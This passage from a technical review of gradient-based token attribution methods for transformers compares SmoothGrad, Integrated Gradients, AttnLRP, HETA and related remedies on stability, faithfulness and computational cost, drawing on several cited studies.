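| Gradient×Input | 0.18 | 0.12 | 56% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | −2.22 | 0.25 | 47% | 5% |
| IG | 4.05 | 1.23 | 68% | 10% |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 96% | 94% |

They conclude that neither SmoothGrad nor IG solves the problem of noisy gradients in large transformers. That is too sweeping for IG, which clearly beat Gradient×Input in three of the four tests and failed badly only on Flan-T5. The evidence for SmoothGrad is weaker, because its only advantage over Gradient×Input was on film reviews, where the difference of 0.13 is less than twice its standard error.

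On Wikipedia, SmoothGrad's ranking did worse than a random order. When the researchers restored its highest-ranked tokens first, the average logit was 0.68, compared with 2.31 for a random order and 2.90 when they restored its lowest-ranked tokens first. Reversing the ranking would therefore have scored +2.22 (2.90 minus 0.68), far above Gradient×Input. Pure noise would have scored close to zero, so SmoothGrad's scores evidently contained some information about the tokens, but with the wrong sign.

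SmoothGrad did better in a test on a newer model. Nguyen and colleagues use attributions to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, towards better answers. They find the three input tokens that most favour a good answer over a bad one, and the three that most favour the bad one. They replace each group with a neutral baseline and measure how the model's internal activations change. They combine these changes over 50 examples into one direction per layer, which they add to the activations when the model answers new questions. A better choice of tokens should give a more useful direction.

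| How the tokens were chosen | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Toxicity (Toxigen) | Use of context (FaithEval) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2% | 48.1% | 68.0% | 50.1% |
| At random | 38.5% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| Vanilla gradient | 41.7% | 55.3% | 69.1% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 45.1% | 58.3% | 71.1% | 58.2% |
| IG | 47.4% | 60.9% | 70.9% | 59.8% |

Even random tokens gave an average gain of 2.7 percentage points, so random selection is the right baseline. Compared with random selection, the vanilla gradient gained 2.6 points more and SmoothGrad 5.4 points more. These differences are modest. On TruthfulQA, where about 690 of the 817 questions were left for testing, SmoothGrad's lead over the vanilla gradient was about 23 questions.

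Steering accuracy tests an attribution only indirectly. It depends on a few tokens with extreme scores, not on the order of the rest, and the later steps could average out many mistakes in individual examples. It also doesn't show whether SmoothGrad would choose the same tokens after a small change to the prompt. Still, if smoothing destroyed most of the information in a large model's gradients, SmoothGrad should not have beaten the vanilla gradient on all three datasets.

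### Stability and accuracy as the noise grows

A method can become steadier and less accurate at the same time. Yeh and colleagues measured both properties on image classifiers, using max-sensitivity for stability and their own version of infidelity for accuracy:

infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here Φ is the list of scores, I is a random perturbation of the input, and E is the average over perturbations. The term I · Φ is the change in output that the scores predict, and the term after it is the actual change. This measure depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so doubling every score can greatly change it without changing the share of tokens needed to flip a prediction.

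On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The two measures didn't always fall together. When the researchers multiplied the gradient by the input, smoothing lowered max-sensitivity on ImageNet from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. On CIFAR-10, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94, but sensitivity didn't change.

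Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation never exceeds the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation at the surrounding inputs. But their guarantee for infidelity requires the model to respond to a perturbation in much the same way across the neighbourhood, while the explanation's errors there are larger and partly cancel out. Strong noise widens the neighbourhood and makes the first condition harder to meet, so they recommend only moderate smoothing.

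A function with one broad wave and one fine ripple shows what happens beyond that point:

f(x) = sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x)

The table gives exact values at x = 0. Max-sensitivity covers all inputs within 0.5 of that point, and the perturbations for infidelity follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Noise scale σ | Smoothed slope | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
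| 0 | 2.00 | 2.11 | 0.314 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.142 |

Max-sensitivity falls with each increase in σ. Infidelity falls at first, because a little noise removes the ripple, and is lowest when σ equals the standard deviation of the perturbations. It then rises as the noise flattens the broad wave too. Someone who tuned σ for stability alone would keep increasing it until the smoothed slope was close to zero everywhere.

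The example also shows a weakness of the infidelity measure. A score of zero at every input would have an infidelity of 0.197, lower than the unsmoothed gradient's 0.314. Smoothing could therefore improve infidelity partly by shrinking scores that were too large, even if it revealed nothing new about the model.

In another experiment by Yeh and colleagues, SmoothGrad lowered infidelity without helping people identify what a classifier relied on. They trained two classifiers on pictures of birds and frogs with captions, one relying on the picture and the other on the caption. They showed attributions to 16 people and asked which half of the image each classifier was using. SmoothGrad lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people were right 47% of the time with the vanilla gradient and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing. With the explanation that minimised infidelity for this task,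 people were right 88% of the time. Each percentage is based on only 32 answers, enough to distinguish 88% from 50% but not 50% from 47%.

### Why the results conflict

Reducing each token's gradient to one score is probably part of the explanation. Suppose each gradient consists of a steady part and a random fluctuation twice as long, in thousands of dimensions. Its norm is then about √(1 + 2²) ≈ 2.24 times the norm of the steady part. This factor is almost the same for every token, so the fluctuation barely changes the ranking by norm, and smoothing can do little to improve it.

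Gradient×Input is much more sensitive to the fluctuation. If the gradient's steady part is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, as two unrelated vectors usually are, it typically contributes only half as much to the dot product as the fluctuation does. The score then has the wrong sign about 31% of the time. Averaging 30 gradients with independent fluctuations reduces the fluctuation to 0.37 times the length of the steady part and the chance of a wrong sign to about 0.3%.

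This fits the large gains for Gradient×Input in translation and agreement. Zafar and colleagues used norms, so it also fits their finding that smoothing left the agreement between retrained classifiers almost unchanged. But it doesn't explain why smoothing reduced the translation transformer's error by 15 points with the mean absolute gradient.

The comparison by Achtibat and colleagues changed both the smoothing and the way the gradient is reduced to one score per token. Their formula for SmoothGrad averages the gradients but, unlike Gradient×Input, doesn't multiply them by the embedding. Their reading-comprehension test compares positive scores with the location of the answer, so each token's score must have a sign. This suggests that they summed the entries of the averaged gradient. This sum estimates how the output would change if every entry of the embedding rose by the same tiny amount,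 which has no clear connection with removing or restoring a token. Its sign could easily be misleading, which might be why the Wikipedia ranking came out backwards.

Testing whether the earlier failure came from how the gradients were reduced to scores would take little computation. From one set of noisy gradients for LLaMA 2, a researcher could calculate the sum of the entries, the norm and the dot product with the original embedding. One more gradient, taken at the original input, would give the unsmoothed version of all three. If smoothed Gradient×Input, which uses the dot product, beat the unsmoothed version, the reduction would be the cause of the earlier failure.

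The studies set σ by different rules, and their values aren't comparable because the effect of a given σ depends on the size of the embedding entries. The translation study used σ = 0.15. Ding and Koehn made the variance proportional to the norm of the embedding matrix. Achtibat and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.25 and chose 0.1 for Wikipedia and the question-answering models and 0.05 for film reviews. Noise with σ = 0.1 is a tenth as long as the embedding if a typical embedding entry is 1, but five times as long if a typical entry is 0.02. In the second case, even σ = 0.01 gives noise half as long as the embedding.

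Since very weak noise changes almost nothing, a search over noise levels that starts low enough should never end up much worse than no smoothing. The result of −2.22 therefore suggests either that the unsmoothed gradient was just as bad under the same reduction, or that even the lowest noise level was too strong for LLaMA 2. Starting the search at zero and expressing σ as a fraction of the average embedding length would distinguish between these explanations.

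The number of noisy copies is a less likely cause. Achtibat and colleagues used 20 copies and the earlier studies used 30, and using 20 instead of 30 makes the random error only about 22% larger.

**Task and text length.** The Wikipedia test used 512-token passages, while most of the agreement tests used single sentences. SmoothGrad adds noise to every token, so a longer text receives far more noise in total. However, the CoNLL documents usually ran to several hundred words, and SmoothGrad passed 96% of those cases on the 247-million-parameter transformer, so length alone is unlikely to be the problem. The kind of prediction may matter more, because choosing between two tags is simpler than choosing the next word from a whole vocabulary. Applying SmoothGrad to both kinds of prediction, with the same model and passages, would show how much this matters.

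Ding and Koehn found a hint that model size matters when they trained smaller transformers with 2 to 8 layers. On the Penn Treebank, SmoothGrad's plausibility was better in shallower models and IG's in deeper ones. On the CoNLL documents, SmoothGrad did about equally well at every depth, and they describe the trends as noisy. The steering results suggest the opposite, since SmoothGrad beat the vanilla gradient on an 8-billion-parameter model, slightly larger than LLaMA 2. A family such as Pythia, whose members differ mainly in size, would allow a cleaner comparison if the task, the reduction and the relative noise level stayed the same.

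The results may differ partly because the tests measured different things. The small-model studies measured plausibility and stability, while the LLaMA 2 tests measured faithfulness by restoring tokens, and an attribution could pass one kind of test and fail the other. This can't explain the reading-comprehension result, because that test also measured plausibility. For Flan-T5, SmoothGrad's top token was in the answer only 5% of the time, compared with 60% for Gradient×Input. To find out how much the choice of measure explains the other results, researchers would need to apply both kinds of test to the same attributions.

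The agreement test would be a good first test to run because it needs only a new last layer and would work on LLaMA 2 with few changes. If it used Gradient×Input, 30 copies and the same noise relative to the embeddings as in 2021, the main differences would be the model and its training. If smoothing still raised the pass rate from around 60% to around 90%, model size could not explain why smoothing failed in 2024. Otherwise, testing models of intermediate size could show where the benefit disappears.

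## What smoothing costs, and cheaper ways to steady the scores

SmoothGrad repeats the gradient computation for every noisy copy of the input, so 30 copies take about 30 times as much computation as the vanilla gradient. Several alternatives are meant to steady the scores by changing the backward pass, the model or the pieces of text that receive scores. Most take less computation than SmoothGrad, though some take more, and few have had their stability measured on language models.

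### Counting the operations

A forward pass, which runs a text through the model once, takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter and token: a multiplication by the weight and an addition. In training, the backward pass takes twice as many, and half of those go into working out how to change the weights. An attribution leaves the weights frozen and can skip that half. A gradient with respect to the input embeddings therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes:

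operations ≈ 4 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 2,000 tokens, this comes to 6.4 × 10¹³ operations. The table compares several methods on a text of that length. The times are for a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a third of the peak rate of an Nvidia A100.

| Method | Equivalent forward passes | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient or Gradient×Input | 2 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 0.6 seconds |
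| SmoothGrad, 30 copies | 60 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 19 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 32 seconds |
| Removing each token in turn | 2,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 11 minutes |
| KernelSHAP | 6,048 | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 32 minutes |

The KernelSHAP figure assumes 2L + 2,048 forward passes for L tokens. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) used this setting in *More Than Words*, taking it from the method's original software.

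For short texts, removing each token in turn takes less computation than SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad with 30 copies takes the equivalent of 60 forward passes whatever the text's length, while removal takes one pass per token, so a 20-token sentence needs only a third of the computation. Removal also measures the effect of an actual edit instead of estimating it from gradients. KernelSHAP takes about 35 times as much computation as SmoothGrad for the same sentence. Achtibat and colleagues left it out of their language-model comparisons for this reason.

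The formula leaves out attention's comparisons between every pair of tokens, and the computation for these grows with the square of the text length. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, they add as much as 10% to the formula's total at 2,000 tokens and double it at about 20,000. Skipping the comparisons that the model masks out halves this extra computation.

Explaining an answer token by token multiplies the computation again, because one backward pass gives the gradient of only one number. A 500-token answer needs 500 gradients, or 15,000 with SmoothGrad. If the answer follows a 2,000-token prompt, each gradient covers about 2,250 tokens on average, so at the same speed plain gradients take 6 minutes and SmoothGrad takes 3 hours. One forward pass computes the predictions for all positions, so the 500 backward passes can share it, which nearly halves both times. Explaining the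 log-probability of the whole answer is much faster, because it takes one gradient, or 30 with SmoothGrad. But it gives a single list of scores for the entire answer, so it can't show which part of the prompt led to which word.

Electricity matters less than the hardware and the waiting time. At the $0.16 per kilowatt-hour and 130 watts per GPU that Achtibat and colleagues assume, the electricity for the three hours would cost about 6 cents.

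### Memory, batching and cached computation

The backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass, so computing a gradient takes more memory than generating text. By a rough count for Llama-3.1-8B, the software has to store about 60,000 numbers per token in each of the 32 layers. In 16-bit precision, they take about 8 GB for 2,000 tokens, on top of 16 GB for the weights.

Processing all 30 noisy copies in one batch would need about 240 GB for these values, and an 80 GB GPU has room for only seven or eight copies. Batching saves time mainly on short texts, where a single pass spends much of its time fetching weights from memory and the copies in a batch can share each fetch. It doesn't reduce the number of operations, so for a long text that already keeps the GPU busy, running the copies one after another takes about as long and needs memory for only one copy.

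Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the intermediate values and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward pass, so a gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes instead of two, or 50% more. If the software stores only the vectors that pass between layers, each copy needs about 0.8 GB instead of 8 GB, and all 30 copies fit on one 80 GB GPU.

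Chat systems avoid repeated work by storing each token's keys and values, the vectors that later tokens use in attention. If two prompts start with the same 1,500 tokens, the system can reuse those tokens' vectors for the second prompt. SmoothGrad adds noise to every embedding from the first token on, so the keys and values differ in every copy and the system has to recompute them. It can reuse vectors only for an opening section that receives neither noise nor scores, such as fixed instructions. Removing one token at a time leaves everything before that token unchanged, so reuse saves about half the work on average.

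### AttnLRP's modified backward pass

AttnLRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, starts its backward pass with the logit of the chosen token. Each operation in the model then passes its share of this number, called relevance, back to its inputs. Achtibat and colleagues use these rules for language models:

| Operation | How it divides relevance |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | In proportion to each input's contribution, weight × input |
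| Activation function | Passes it on unchanged |
| Product of two computed values | Half to each |
| Softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ | xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ) to input i |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Passes it on unchanged |

For instance, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. The rule for products applies to attention weights times values, queries times keys, and the gated units in feed-forward layers.

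There are reasons to expect these rules to give steadier scores. Passing relevance unchanged through an activation function is equivalent to replacing the function's slope with its output divided by its input. For Swish, u · sigmoid(u), that ratio is sigmoid(u), which changes at a rate of at most 0.25, while the true slope changes at a rate of up to 0.5. The rule for normalisation layers treats the scaling factor as a constant, which avoids the near-cancellation that Ali and colleagues identified in Gradient×Input.

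The softmax rule still uses the local slope, so saturation remains a problem. If a token's attention score is 6 above that of its only competitor, and the competitor has no relevance, the rule passes only 1.5% of the token's relevance on to the query and key. The token can still receive credit through its value vector, because relevance is split equally between attention weights and values where the two are multiplied.

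AttnLRP takes about as much computation as the vanilla gradient, since it needs one forward and one backward pass with a few extra operations per layer. With checkpointing, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. But it needs the attention weights, which FlashAttention avoids storing. For 4,096 tokens in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, storing all these weights in 16-bit precision takes 34 GB.

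Achtibat and colleagues measured time and memory on four A100 GPUs with 160 GB in total. For LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, AttnLRP ran out of memory before reaching 4,096 tokens, while methods that remove or alter tokens could handle the full length because they store no values for a backward pass. The model's weights alone take 140 GB in 16-bit precision, which left little memory for AttnLRP.

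AttnLRP clearly beat SmoothGrad on faithfulness in LLaMA 2, and several of its new rules contributed to that result. The older method by Ali and colleagues, which treats attention weights as constants, scored 7.85 on Wikipedia. The new attention rules raised the score to 9.49, and the rule for gated feed-forward layers raised it to 10.93.

These experiments test accuracy, so they don't show whether the scores stay the same after a small edit. The closest evidence is the researchers' judgement, from how the maps look, that language models "lack visible noise", while noise is pronounced in vision transformers, where they add another rule to suppress it. AttnLRP draws no random numbers, so repeated runs on the same model agree apart from rounding. But it has no mechanism for removing differences between models trained with different seeds, and Bogaert and colleagues found large ones with an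 older variant of LRP.

### When regrouping a formula changes the scores

Like other versions of LRP, AttnLRP can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product x₁x₂x₃, which equals 24 at the inputs 2, 3 and 4.

If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃ and outputs 24, the rule for products gives 12 to x₃ and splits the other 12 equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃) instead, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The three inputs are equally important, because setting any one to zero lowers the output by 24. With either grouping, Gradient×Input gives each input 24, and Integrated Gradients (IG) from a zero baseline gives each input 8.

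To see how much this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues trained a small attention network without a softmax on handwritten digits. Without the softmax, the network can multiply queries, keys and values in either of two orders and get the same output. The AttnLRP scores for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79, while the IG scores agreed perfectly. Neither method's scores matched the effects of removing single pixels. Their correlations with those effects were about 0.07 for AttnLRP in one order and −0.07 in the other, and −0.37 for IG. A method can therefore give equivalent networks the same scores even when those scores are inaccurate.

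In a normal transformer, the two multiplications can't be reordered because there is a softmax between them, but the softmax rule has a similar weakness. Suppose two attention scores are 1 and 0, and the resulting attention weights have relevances of 1 and 0. The rule gives the scores relevances of 0.27 and 0. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the softmax output unchanged, but the rule now gives them 0.54 and −0.27. Two trained models could differ in this way, because adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's attention scores equally. Some of the disagreement between LRP scores from different seeds may come from differences in how the models arrange the same calculation.

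You et al. also compared the scores from both LRP variants with the effect of masking single words in BERT. On film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the older method, which sends no relevance through the softmax. On full reviews, it was 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for the older method. AttnLRP ranked higher on LLaMA 2, but that test also used a different measure. Masking one word at a time misses the importance of words that can stand in for each other, so a low correlation doesn't always mean the scores are wrong. Still, the BERT result is a good reason to check AttnLRP against the effect of removing words before relying on it for a new model.

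### Adding curvature and masking

HETA, the method by Pramanik and colleagues, uses the Hessian to capture effects that a flat gradient misses. It scores token i for a given target word as

Mᵢ(βSᵢ + γIᵢ).

Mᵢ is token i's share of the attention flow that reaches the target position, and the shares add up to 1. Sᵢ is the curvature with respect to the token's embedding, which the method estimates by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors. Iᵢ measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the method masks token i. The researchers set β and γ to 0.5.

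The stress test on Phi-3 Medium measured stability across inputs. Curvature alone was the least stable version tested, so it doesn't explain the full method's stability. With masking alone, the standard deviation under noise was 0.022, slightly below the full method's 0.025, but the correlation between token rankings after rephrasing was only 0.70, compared with 0.91 for the full method.

Two versions in this experiment should have ranked tokens identically, because one left out Mᵢ and the other gave every token the same Mᵢ, which only rescales the scores. Their correlations after rephrasing still differed, at 0.68 and 0.61. Differences of that size may be noise, but the gap between 0.91 and 0.70 is three times as large.

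Pramanik and colleagues also give a proof that small changes to an embedding can change a score only slightly. The proof treats Mᵢ as fixed, but changing an embedding changes the attention weights and so Mᵢ as well. It therefore covers only part of the score.

In another test, they changed the settings for generating text, such as the sampling temperature, and found that HETA's average quality scores moved by less than 1%, compared with 2% to 5% for most other methods. This is weak evidence about the stability of an attribution, because the formula doesn't use the sampling temperature once the text and the target word are fixed. They didn't compare retrained models, and they didn't compare HETA with SmoothGrad.

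HETA also takes far more computation than SmoothGrad if the software follows the formula. Masking 2,000 tokens one at a time takes 2,000 forward passes. Multiplying the Hessian by a random vector takes about as much computation as two gradients, or four forward passes, so using one random vector per token adds the equivalent of 8,000 more. All 10,000 would take about 53 minutes on the 8-billion-parameter model in the table above. The researchers reduce the computation by splitting long texts into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and approximating the Hessian.

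The running times in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the paper reports 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens on one A100, or less than half a second per text. Masking each of the 512 tokens in one text should take about 10 seconds even at the GPU's peak speed, and reusing the computation before each masked token would only halve that. The paper reports the same 455 seconds for texts of 1,024 tokens. Either the program skips much of what the formula requires or the times are wrong, so they're not a safe basis for planning.

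HETA predicted the effects of interventions better than gradients did. The researchers replaced each token's internal contribution with one from another run and measured how far the target's log-probability fell. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation between token rankings and these drops was 0.75 for HETA and 0.40 for token gradients. We would expect HETA to do better on such a test, since it already includes the measured effect of masking each token. This result supports using HETA when accuracy matters more than speed, but not as a lower-compute replacement for SmoothGrad.

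### Averaging over retrained models

The most direct way to remove differences between seeds is to train several models and average their attributions. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) did this for image classifiers in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They trained 30 networks per architecture from different random weights. For each photograph, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the size of the average map by the size of the variation around it.

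For the vanilla gradient, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 across three architectures and two datasets, so the seed-dependent part was larger than the part the networks shared. At these ratios, maps from two separately trained networks would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to 0.25.

Smoothing the input didn't solve this. Integrated Gradients had ratios of 0.58 to 0.74 alone and 0.47 to 0.88 with SmoothGrad. Smoothing helped on CIFAR-10 but not on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. This agrees with the results for BERT-type classifiers, where SmoothGrad left the overlap between retrained models almost unchanged.

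Averaging over n networks raises the ratio by a factor of √n, about 5.5 for 30 networks and 7 for 50. Two averages of 30 networks each would have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.85 to 0.9. Fixing the starting weights can't replace averaging. When every network started from the same weights and only the random choices during training differed, the ratio for single networks rose from 0.69 to just 0.83.

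The same calculation suggests a large gain for text. Bogaert and colleagues found average correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 between the LRP scores of retrained French classifiers. If two models have a correlation of r and their differences are independent, two averages of k models each have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With k = 30, this gives predicted values of 0.84 and 0.96. The predictions cover only the variation between classifiers that share a pretrained encoder, so any error from the encoder itself would remain in the average.

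Training takes the most compute, at about 6 operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning an encoder with 110 million parameters on 10 million tokens takes about a minute at the speed assumed above, so 30 copies take about half an hour. Pretraining one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take one such GPU about 230 years. Once the models are trained, explaining a text takes one gradient per model, the same as SmoothGrad with an equal number of noisy copies.

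Averaging across models also gives scores for the group rather than for any one model. In the invented example where one model gives "witty" 5 and "charming" 1, and the other does the reverse, the average is 3 for each word, which describes neither model. Woerl and colleagues want to learn which features of the data are related to an outcome, such as signs of disease in tissue samples. The average suits that purpose, but not the debugging of a single deployed model, unless the deployed system itself averages the models' logits, in which case the average gradient is exactly the system's gradient.

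### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

A text has fewer sentences than tokens, which leaves less room for the ranking to change. Zafar and colleagues tested this on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using BERT, RoBERTa and their two distilled versions. They ran KernelSHAP on 1,000 texts per dataset, removing whole sentences instead of tokens. They then compared the overlap in the top quarter of sentences with the overlap in the top quarter of tokens.

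When they ran the method ten times on the same model and text, the median overlap was higher for sentences in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 12 to 67 percentage points. Between models trained from different seeds, it was higher by 5 to 22 points on the reviews and abstracts but lower by 4 to 25 points on the Wikipedia articles. The task for those articles was to detect promotional writing, and that tone may run through many sentences, giving each model several equally good ones to rely on.

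Repeated runs agree more closely because a text of 11 sentences has only 2,048 possible subsets. That is fewer than the settings allow, so the method can try them all and has no sampling error. For a text of 200 tokens, it can try only a tiny fraction of the subsets.

For BERT on film reviews, two models trained with different seeds had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of texts, but never the same top quarter of tokens. Part of this difference may come from the measure, which favours sentences. In a text with four sentences, the top quarter is a single sentence, and two random rankings agree on it a quarter of the time. Two random rankings of 200 tokens would practically never have the same top 50.

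For gradient methods, the usual approach is to add up the token scores within each sentence. This takes almost no extra computation, but it doesn't always reduce noise. Suppose a sentence has 25 tokens with independent errors of equal size. If all the tokens contribute equally, the sum has five times the signal-to-noise ratio of a single token. If only one token matters, the other 24 add only error, and the sum's ratio is a fifth of that token's. When Zafar and colleagues added up KernelSHAP's token scores, the sentence scores often varied more between runs than the token scores did.

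They also summed IG scores over whole sentences. In most cases, sentence scores agreed more closely between seeds than token scores did, but they were also closer to an untrained model's scores, so some of the agreement may have nothing to do with the task. The researchers didn't test whether sentence scores stay stable when the text is reworded.

Sentence scores are more stable than token scores but less detailed. From a single score for "An easy 7 / 10 for the acting alone", a reader can't tell that a classifier relies on the rating. To test whether readers might still find whole sentences easier to use, the researchers asked people to label texts with or without highlights. On film reviews, people were right 87% of the time without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted tokens. On Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 65% and 61%. The difference between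 sentences and tokens wasn't statistically significant on either dataset after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Smoother activation functions

Replacing ReLU with a smoother function, commonly softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), removes the kinks where ReLU's slope jumps. The slope of softplus is sigmoid(u), which is also the average slope of a ReLU when noise from a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, is added to its input u. For a single unit, softplus therefore gives the smoothed gradient in one pass and without sampling error. In a deep network, noise added to the embeddings reaches later units in a different form, so using softplus is no longer equivalent to averaging over noise.

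Replacing ReLU with softplus in a trained model changes the model's outputs. At u = 0, ReLU gives 0 and softplus gives 0.69. The sharper version log(1 + eᵏᵘ)/k reduces this error to 0.69/k, but its slope can change at a rate of up to k/4, so keeping the outputs close to the original means giving up most of the smoothing. Training a new model with the smoother function avoids the mismatch but takes more compute.

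The experiments used images. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that smoother activations gave less grainy gradients, but graininess describes the pattern within one map, not how stable the map is after a change. Woerl and colleagues used softplus in one architecture, VGG19, on Imagenette and found no qualitative difference in how much the maps varied between seeds. They list no ReLU version of VGG19 on Imagenette, so the comparison is only approximate, but the softplus network's ratio of 0.59 was no better than that of a ReLU network with a different architecture.

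Language models would gain little from this remedy, because most already use smooth activations and their other sources of curvature would remain.
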